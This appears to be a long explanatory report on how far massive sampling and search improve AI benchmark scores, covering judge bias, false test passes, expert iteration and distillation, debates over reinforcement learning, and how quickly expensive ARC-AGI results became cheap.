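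The differences between a judge's scores can be small, though. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* for 180 agent runs on 36 command-line tasks, each with both successes and failures. The median gap in scores was 0.049, and for 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. A judge can still rank runs correctly with gaps that small, but a little noise would be enough to change its choice.

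Averaging many judgements reduces noise, so it might seem that a judge with enough compute would eventually find the right sample. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested this with two small open models that judged their own answers. For each pair of one right and one wrong answer, let p be the probability that the judge ranks the wrong one at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

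p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared *bias* and the second is the *variance*. If the judge usually prefers the right answer but makes occasional random errors, averaging more judgements drives p towards 0 and both parts disappear. If the judge usually prefers the wrong answer, averaging drives p towards 1, and the variance disappears only because the judge now makes the same mistake every time.

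In their experiments, variance kept falling with more compute, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimated by extrapolation that bias would make up 91–99% of the remaining error at large budgets. Their own method, which scores answers in random groups of four, beat the best earlier method by up to 7 points, but with 128 samples per problem, its accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

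Larger models may judge better, so 14.3 points is not a good estimate for the best current systems. But a judge that always picked the best attempt would still raise their scores substantially. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line tasks, counting the best of five attempts instead of one raises GPT-6 Astra's score by 13.0 points and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.9.

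### When wrong answers pass

A wrong program can also pass a test suite. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) consider a model that keeps writing programs until one passes the tests and then submits that one. They show that false passes put an upper limit on the model's accuracy that more samples cannot raise.

In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, about 58% of short programming tasks were easy for the model, and it got 87% of its attempts at them right. The other 42% were hard, and it got 13% right. The tests used to check its programs accepted all the right ones, but also 25% of the wrong ones.

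On a hard task, then, 13% of attempts are right and pass, while 0.87 × 25% ≈ 22% are wrong and pass. Of the programs that pass, only 13 ÷ (13 + 21.75) ≈ 37% are right. The same calculation for an easy task gives 96%. If the model can try as often as it likes, every task ends with a program that passes, and the overall accuracy is

0.58 × 96% + 0.42 × 37% ≈ 72%.

Here is how the model gets there:

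| Attempts allowed | Right program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

If another model gets more than 72% right in a single attempt, this model can't match that score, no matter how many attempts it gets. With a perfect checker, it would eventually solve every problem.

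By the third attempt, new submissions are wrong more often than right, because most of the unsolved tasks are hard. Even if computation is free, the model should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and it shouldn't try at all if a wrong program does ten times that much harm.

Stroebl and colleagues also tested the idea directly, using the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker and much larger sets of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

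One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The ceiling depends on the quality of the tests and on submitting the first program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the effect to tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling. AlphaCode's grouping could do better than 37% on hard tasks if the wrong programs fail in different ways, since the right ones might then form the largest group. But if most of the wrong programs share one mistake, grouping fails the same way the vote for 72 did.

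Checkers that reject correct answers do less damage than checkers that accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected programs known to be correct. Drawing more samples can usually make up for this, unless the tests reject every correct program the model writes.

Exact measurements don't remove the problem either. A timer measured every improvement in METR's NanoGPT speedrun experiment, yet the maintainer would have adopted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up.

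### Knoop's two conditions

ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop generalized from results like these in his December 2025 review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025). He claimed that current systems can reliably automate a field of tasks, with "no new science needed", if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the tasks give feedback that a system can verify.

He pointed to gold-level scores at the mathematics olympiad, a perfect score at an international programming contest, and progress on ARC-AGI-2. He also warned that collecting knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, specialised work. In his view, many and perhaps most of the problems AI could automate cost too much to automate for now.

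Knoop claims that the two conditions are enough. His examples can't show that they are necessary, because they all come from fields with good feedback. The knowledge condition is also hard to test, since anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying the model didn't know enough.

The speedrun is a difficult case for the claim. It seems to meet both conditions, since its feedback is exact and much has been written publicly about training language models. Yet the agents' progress stalled after a few thousand dollars of spending, so "reliably automatable" can't mean that agents will match people at every budget.

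### Research without an answer key

Much AI research lacks the kind of feedback Knoop requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would grade a conference submission.

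The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the research was poor, and the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and one stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours.

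Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of money was not the reason. Each could also send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The agents had feedback that pointed in the right direction but did not use it well, so the lack of a way to check their work does not fully explain their failure. The AI reviewer also listed the most serious problems among many minor ones, which made the serious ones easy to underrate.

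With massive sampling, an agent could write 1,000 papers and let the reviewer choose, but this would help only if the reviewer could recognise a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether it could, because both papers it reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem limited to one model.

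OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more tasks but in less detail. It describes how the company's own researchers used coding agents. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a short hint or a rescue, so this figure doesn't show how much of the work people did.

The count includes only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, so it probably over-represents work that is easier to check. Even on these tasks, agents often had help. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues similarly found that agents handled the engineering but struggled to choose a direction. However, open-ended research is also longer and vaguer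 than a contest problem, so neither source can show how much of the difficulty comes just from answers being hard to check.

### From grid puzzles to other work

o3-preview had to choose its own answers to reach 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but grid puzzles are unusually well suited to making that choice. Each has one right output grid, so a system can count identical answers, and the rules allow two submissions. If 36 and 72 were grids, a voting system could submit both.

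In most paid work, answers can't be checked automatically or chosen by majority vote. Voting fails because no two drafts of a research paper or business plan will be identical, which Stroebl and colleagues list among its known limits. A judge can still score the drafts, so sampling can help even where answers can't be checked. On current evidence, though, judges recover only part of the gain that checking would give, and most of that part comes from the first hundred or so samples.

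A person could check the drafts instead, but only if there are few of them. At ten minutes per draft, reading six takes an hour and reading 1,024 takes about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks. With that many drafts, it would usually be faster for the person to do the task.

For this reason, o3-preview's 75.7% with six samples is better evidence of general ability than the 11.8 points it gained with 1,024. People could use six samples in almost any job, even without an automatic checker. The extra points came from a procedure that needs a practical way to choose among a thousand answers. In most other work, such a gain shows what a model might do if someone built a reliable checker, and Knoop thinks this still costs too much for many tasks.

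## Whether search can be trained into a cheaper model

A score reached through massive search suggests that a model could match it with far less compute only if training can teach a model to give the search's answers directly. Experiments with board games show fairly clearly how much of what a search finds a neural network can learn. The evidence from language models is less clear, and researchers still disagree about whether training adds new solutions or mostly helps a model find the ones it could already reach more quickly.

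### One round of expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the method *expert iteration*. A slow search (the expert) finds good answers, and a fast neural network (the apprentice) learns to give them directly. The two then improve each other in turn, as in the AlphaZero models that Jones trained.

In one round with a language model, a developer might start with 1,000 problems, each of which the model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts. The developer draws 1,000 samples per problem, a million in all, and a checker finds about 1,000 correct ones. Some problems get several correct samples by chance, so about 632 problems have at least one and 368 have none. The developer then trains the model on only the correct samples.

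The model could simply memorise those answers, so the figure to watch is its success rate on similar problems that were not in the training set. Suppose each round multiplies the odds of success on those by ten:

| Rounds completed | Success rate per attempt | Average samples needed for one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 101 |
| 2 | 9% | 11 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 91% | 1.1 |

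Finding one right answer per problem in each of the four rounds takes about 1,114 samples. The first round takes 1,000 of them, and the other three together take only about 114.

The factor of ten is made up, but there is a reason to expect a constant factor. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In the simplest case, with a penalty of strength λ, the best possible model has

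new odds = old odds × e^(1/λ)

on every problem. Odds of zero stay at zero, whatever the factor.

Real training falls short of this ideal. Anthony and colleagues note that in each round, the network can learn to do no better than the search it imitates, which in the example solves 63% of problems with 1,000 samples. They add that the network usually copies the search imperfectly.

With language models, checking answers is another problem. If one sample in 1,000 is right and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, it keeps about ten wrong samples for every right one in the first round (999 × 1% ≈ 10), and the model mostly learns mistakes. Many reinforcement-learning experiments also draw only eight samples per problem. At the same success rate, eight samples have less than a 1% chance of including a right answer, so these experiments would seldom produce the rare successes that massive sampling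 finds.

### How much search a network absorbs

In a board game, the rules determine the winner, and the same network can play with or without a search. Using Hex on a 9×9 board, Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. After learning from the search's choices in 400,000 positions, the network matched the search's playing strength without looking ahead, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

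The network then guided a new search, which beat the original one in 97% of games. The original search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. So searching was still worthwhile after the network had caught up, because a better network improved the search.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero ran a similar loop on a much larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that the final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055.

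Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet it was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors in this comparison. Two years later, a network without search could nearly match an older program that relied on search, but it was still far weaker than the same network combined with search.

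A later DeepMind experiment trained a network to copy a chess engine's search once, instead of in a repeated loop. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They estimated that this would have taken 8,864 days without parallel processing. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

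The table gives ratings for Silver and colleagues' Go program and for the chess programs that Ruoss and colleagues compared. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which also learned from their own games, the rating without search is for the stronger of two ways of playing.

| System | Network alone | With search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
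| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its Stockfish teacher (chess) | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |

The Go and chess gaps aren't comparable, since the searches differ in length and each game has its own rating scale. But in all four cases the search still adds a lot. A gap of 412 rating points means Stockfish would score about 91% in a match against the network trained to imitate it. Nearly doubling the network, from 136 million parameters to 270 million, raised its rating by only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a still larger one would catch up. Hex may have been easier because the first search its network was trained to imitate was fairly weak and the board was small.

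Even so, the chess network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Stockfish helped a little by picking the move in some clearly won positions, where the network tended to delay the win. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also credits a newer Leela network (2026) with grandmaster-level play without search, but the paper's own match was five wins over a player rated a little above 2100, well below grandmaster level.

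None of this reduced the compute needed to play chess. Ruoss and colleagues call their networks impractically slow and expect them to do badly in computer tournaments that limit compute. A model trained to play without search can still use more compute per move than the search it replaced.

### Copying DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to do something similar with language models is DeepSeek's January 2025 release of R1, which included several smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning. This is distillation in which the smaller models learn to copy one long chain of reasoning instead of a search through many samples.

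Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with the Qwen mathematics model it was built from. The distilled model had clearly higher coverage at every number of samples they tried. So R1's reasoning made the smaller model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and also gave it solutions it would rarely or never have found itself.

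Other developers then trained the distilled models further with reinforcement learning. Yang tested some of the resulting models on 1,060 competition mathematics problems. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 60% in a single attempt, and further training raised this to 68% or 72%, depending on the developer. Further training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 74% to 78% or 80%. These models are small, but Yang allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so they may still search a good deal within a single attempt.

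### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Distillation needs a teacher stronger than the model being trained. A developer that wants to turn its own best model's search into a cheaper successor has no stronger teacher, so it has to train on the successes that model finds. Yue and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning on such successes adds any new ability.

Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models, which hadn't had this training, overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 samples per problem.

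On AIME 2024, the trained models solved almost no problems that the base models couldn't. Their reasoning was also text that the base model would readily have produced. Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was just guessing. On 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24.

As training went on, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them.

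For example, suppose a model can try algebra or geometry on each problem. Out of 100 problems, 80 can be solved only by algebra and the other 20 only by geometry. The base model tries algebra 60% of the time. Because algebra usually works, training raises this to 99%.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Solved with 1 sample | 56% | 79% |
| Solved with 3 samples | 91% | 81% |
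| Solved with 100 samples | 100% | 93% |

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves a general version of this. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training step that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must outscore the trained model when both get enough samples.

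But Liu assumes that a model has a fixed list of strategies and that training can only change how often the model uses each one. This is close to assuming the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve. Liu also shows that the trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu reports no new training runs, so whether real models satisfy the proof's conditions is an open question.

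### The crossovers under closer inspection

Yang reran the comparison with better statistics and found that many of the crossovers are hard to tell from noise. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues relied on appeared to fall behind their base models, but only one of these losses was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant once Yang corrected for the number of models tested. The losses may still be real, since Yang estimated that for another model, tested on 1,000 problems, the test would miss a real loss of the observed size about four times in five.

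The limit on answer length can also determine whether a trained model falls behind its base model. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of room on 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version on 12.2%. The trained model never fell behind at that limit, but it did on the same problems when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

Yang therefore ran a cleaner test with the longer limit and 1,060 problems, none of which appeared in a training set that several of these models share or build on. The percentages are for the distilled R1 models and their successors:

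| Trained model | Gain with 1 sample | Difference with 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models have statistically reliable losses, but neither larger model does. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that larger trained models kept their lead, but it tested only up to 16 samples, too few for most crossovers to appear. Yang trained four more small models with reinforcement learning and tested them with up to 4,096 samples. All four fell behind at around 200 samples and stayed behind. A model trained on example solutions instead of with reinforcement learning stayed ahead throughout, as did the distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

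Most of the damage from reinforcement learning is limited to a few problems. Yang found that accuracy collapsed on 2–3% of the problems a base model could solve, because the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. Starting it off with up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning usually didn't help. On average, though, training improved accuracy on hard problems. So reinforcement learning doesn't seem to steadily sacrifice accuracy on hard problems to improve it on easy ones, at least for these models.

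### Would longer training help?

Some researchers reply to Yue and colleagues that the training was too short. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the claim that reinforcement learning does find new solutions, given enough time and unfamiliar kinds of task. The main evidence for this reply is ProRL. In Yang's test, it had the largest gain with one sample but still scored below its base model with 128. This counts against the idea that longer training always removes the crossover. It is a weaker test of the claim about unfamiliar tasks, because the base model had already been trained on competition mathematics.

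*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, which increasingly cancelled the gain. Coverage did rise above the base model's on difficult tests when training used only problems on which all eight attempts had failed, presumably because this discouraged the usual wrong answers.

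As with the Pythia models, though, failing repeatedly doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the newly solvable problems could have been solvable before.

The survey's summary of the dispute seems about right on current evidence: reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do, and may add something new near the edge of its ability.

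### A forecast and a ceiling

If training mainly turns coverage into pass@1, then a base model's score with heavy sampling predicts how well its trained successor will do in a single attempt. That score is also an upper limit, because training would not help with problems the base model has no chance of solving.

Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning methods and tested the results on new problems of the same kind. Even with the best method, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt (pass@1) was 42.6 points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). The base model's coverage would therefore have been a far too optimistic prediction of the trained model's pass@1.

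Rare successes stay fairly rare after training. Yang looked at problems that base models had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts. Where training helped, it typically multiplied the success rate by two to seven, depending on the model. A success rate of 1 in 128 would therefore rise to roughly 2–5%. A whole training run raised the rate by less than a single round does in the tenfold example, though runs that drew more samples per problem might do better.

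The effect of training on individual problems is even harder to predict. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other.

o3-preview's extra 11.8 points may have been an easier case, if Lambert is right about the majority vote. An answer that already turns up in 20% of samples needs only a fourfold increase in its odds to reach 50%, which is within the range of improvement that Yang saw. A score that depended on one right program among 10,000 would be much harder to convert.

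The ceiling also applies only to one base model. A developer can train a larger model, add new data or train on a stronger model's outputs, as with the R1 models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also distinguishes ordinary reinforcement learning, which mostly reweights a model's own samples, from methods that add outside information. Coverage therefore helps estimate what training on a model's own successes might achieve, but it is a poor guide to the limits of the next generation of models.

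### What the conversion costs

Even when search can be trained into a cheaper model, the training may require too much compute. Ord estimated in October 2025 that matching the benefit of 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

He got this from the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more test-time compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the rise. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take two such increases, or about 10,000 times as much training. Later curves for o3 looked similar. Jones found a much better rate in Hex, where 10 times as much training made up for cutting search by a factor of about 15.

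The extra training is worth its cost only if the model produces enough answers. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run costs $1 million and each answer costs 1 cent. Searching 100 times longer raises the cost to $1 per answer. Training 10,000 times longer instead costs about $10 billion and saves 99 cents per answer, so it pays for itself after about 10 billion answers. A popular chatbot could produce that many, but few specialised tasks come up that often.

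Ord expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would stop being cheap as its share of the training budget grew. If it makes up 1% of the budget, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. At half the budget, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He took a chart from xAI as a sign that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025.

He also argued that most of the gain comes from models learning to make good use of longer reasoning. In his example, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens per answer as a base model. If he is right, training has moved much of the search into a single sample, and users still pay for the extra tokens.

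Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that there was too little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had estimated the slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Algorithms and training tasks have probably improved since then.

Epoch AI, for example, pointed to a reinforcement-learning method with more than twice the slope of a common alternative. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100 and make the two kinds of compute equally effective. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not hold at their scale.

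Despite the size of that correction, Epoch AI accepts parts of Ord's argument. It agrees that, for tasks a model can solve at all, adding test-time compute often looks more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, and that much of the benefit comes through longer answers, though it notes that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. Ord's exact number deserves little weight, but his reason for doubting that training will quickly replace a large search still holds.

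### Brittle copies

Distillation avoids much of this cost because a small model can learn from reasoning that a frontier model has already produced. Epoch AI counts it among the main ways that an ability becomes cheaper. But it says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, though it gives no measurements for this. It also suspects that a model below some size can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however good the model it learns from.

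In a similar case from chess, Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero's 95.6% with search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had already reported closing the puzzle gap with a better way of training on Stockfish's estimates. In full games, though, Ruoss and colleagues' network was 171 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero with search, so it would be expected to score only about 27% against it.

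A chess master who reviewed the games thought the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more than people do. Such mistakes are more likely to affect a full game than a puzzle that ends in a few moves. ARC-AGI-1 consists entirely of short puzzles, so a distilled model could match o3-preview's score there and still be much less reliable on long tasks.

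## How long expensive results took to become cheap

o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 cost about 900 times what a person would have charged. Within 14 months, a model on general sale beat that score for about a tenth of a person's charge. The time between a score's first expensive appearance and its first appearance at or below human cost is the *lag*. On the ARC puzzles, the lags have been short. The record in mathematics is thinner, because companies have said how long their systems took at the olympiad but not what they spent.

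### ARC-AGI-1

The ratios in the last column assume that a person gets $5 per puzzle, roughly what ARC Prize paid.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Human-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | 5 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | 900 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | $1.47 | 0.3 |
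| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | $44 (estimate) | 9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.65 | 2.3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 0.1 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | – | – |

At first the sceptics seemed to be right. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53%, 34 points less than o3-preview's large run. ARC Prize received answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles and marked the rest wrong, but seven more correct answers would have raised the score only to 60%. At high effort, o3 answered just 37 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder, so ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for chat and products, and that customers would get less test-time compute than o3-preview had used.

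By the end of the year, several models had caught up. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview scored exactly 87.5% for about a hundredth of o3-preview's cost. It also reports that GPT-5.2 Pro became the first model to pass 90%, for about 390 times less than o3-preview. Both still cost more than a person. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes ARC Prize's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came later and scored 98% for 52 cents, nearly 9,000 times less than o3-preview's large run.

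The 87.5% score therefore took at most 14 months to become cheap. The 75.7% that o3-preview reached with six samples took at most 12 months, since Claude Opus 4.5 beat that score for $1.47. The two scores seem to have become cheap within a few months of each other, even though the higher one had cost about 170 times as much, because each new model did better on easy and hard puzzles alike.

### Fewer tokens, not cheaper ones

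A system can cost less to run because each token is cheaper or because it uses fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro's entire saving came from using fewer tokens.

o3-preview's $4,560 is 57 million tokens at $80 per million. GPT-5.2 Pro charges $168 per million output tokens, so $11.65 buys at most 69,000. The price per token roughly doubled, while the number of tokens fell more than 800-fold. A single o3-preview sample ran to about 56,000 tokens, so GPT-5.2 Pro spent little more text on a whole puzzle than o3-preview had spent on one of its 1,024 attempts.

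Some of the search may now be hidden from users. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-5.2 Pro works, and it charges 12 times as much per token for it as for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If the higher price covers a dozen hidden attempts per answer, the true count would be about 830,000 tokens per puzzle, still about 70 times fewer than o3-preview used.

Wasted tokens explain only a small part of the nearly 9,000-fold fall in cost, so most of it needs another explanation, such as better models. Reasoning systems can certainly waste tokens. ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a later system, spent 138,000 reasoning tokens on a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. o3-preview drew 1,024 samples for every puzzle, including the three-quarters that it could solve with six. But if it had stopped after six on those, the average cost would have fallen only fourfold, to about $1,100 (0.757 × $26 + 0.243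 × $4,560).

The size of the fall also depends on which estimate of o3-preview's cost is used. ARC Prize's figures for the large run have ranged from $3,400 to $30,000 per puzzle, so the fall to 52 cents would be anywhere from 6,500-fold to 58,000-fold. This makes any annual rate calculated from the fall uncertain, but it doesn't affect the lag, because every estimate is hundreds of times above human pay. The $44 for Deep Think is provisional too. A note in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* about estimates that assume Gemini 3 Pro's prices probably refers to it.

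### A search overtaken by the next model

ARC-AGI-2 allows a cleaner comparison because it has results for Gemini 3 Pro with a search, the same model without it, and the model's next version. The search was a refinement loop from Poetiq. Such software, which feeds a model its inputs and manages its attempts, is called a *harness*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
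| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | $0.96 |

Poetiq's harness added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. About two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored another 23 points higher and cost 15 cents more per puzzle than Gemini 3 Pro alone. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder than the older ones, so a person would probably charge more than $5 for one. Even if a person charged only $5, the lag had ended by February 2026.

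No published evidence shows that Google trained the search into its next model, and the GPT-5.2 results suggest that it didn't need to. A different company released GPT-5.2 Thinking in the same month as Poetiq's result, and the model nearly matched that result for $1.90. Better models were evidently coming whether or not anyone ran the search, so Poetiq's result was a good preview of their scores but probably didn't help produce them.

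Cheap models catch up with the scores that earlier models reached through search, but paying for more computation with the new models still raises scores. GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5.2 Thinking by 1.3 points, or one or two puzzles out of 120, at about eight times the cost. A new version of Deep Think, which turned out to be Gemini 3.1 Pro run in a special configuration, scored 84.6%, 7.6 points more than the ordinary model.

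In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on these puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap still required new science and ideas. The first claim has held up well, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% within a year. The second is harder to judge. They were thinking of the ARC Prize contest, where the winning entry scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost almost five times as much per puzzle, which was cheap compared with a person but not by the contest's standard.

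### Practice on public puzzles

The most serious objection to relying on these lags is that the later models had practised on similar puzzles. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles off the internet so that models can't memorise the answers. But the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so training on enough public puzzles prepares a model for the test. Chollet and colleagues assert that this is now happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. They also warn that ARC Prize has had to send the semi-private puzzles to companies' servers to test commercial models, which carries some risk of a leak.

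Their main evidence was that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being told it. Its direct successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the 52-cent record, so the objection applies to the most impressive number in the table. ARC Prize can't say how many points the practice added.

But o3-preview had also trained on ARC puzzles. Since both the $4,560 and the 52-cent results came from systems with this practice, practice alone can't explain the fall in cost unless the later model had much more of it. However, OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released o3 directly on ARC, and that model scored 53%. Lack of practice may explain part of its shortfall, but it was also a different model with less compute, so we don't know how large that part is.

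A test in a different format, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, gives a better idea of how well the skill that became cheap carries over to other tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 18 entries from June to November 2026 that scored at least 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and also have an ARC-AGI-3 score. Seven of them scored below 6% on the games.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
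| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small beats o3-preview's 87.5% on the puzzles by nine points but can barely play the games. If models had solved the puzzles through a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, we would expect more of that ability to carry over to the games. But the games also require a player to explore, remember what it has tried and work out the goal, and the harness can greatly affect the score. The low game scores are a reason not to treat a cheap 87.5% as proof of a broad ability, but they don't show that the puzzle scores came from practice.

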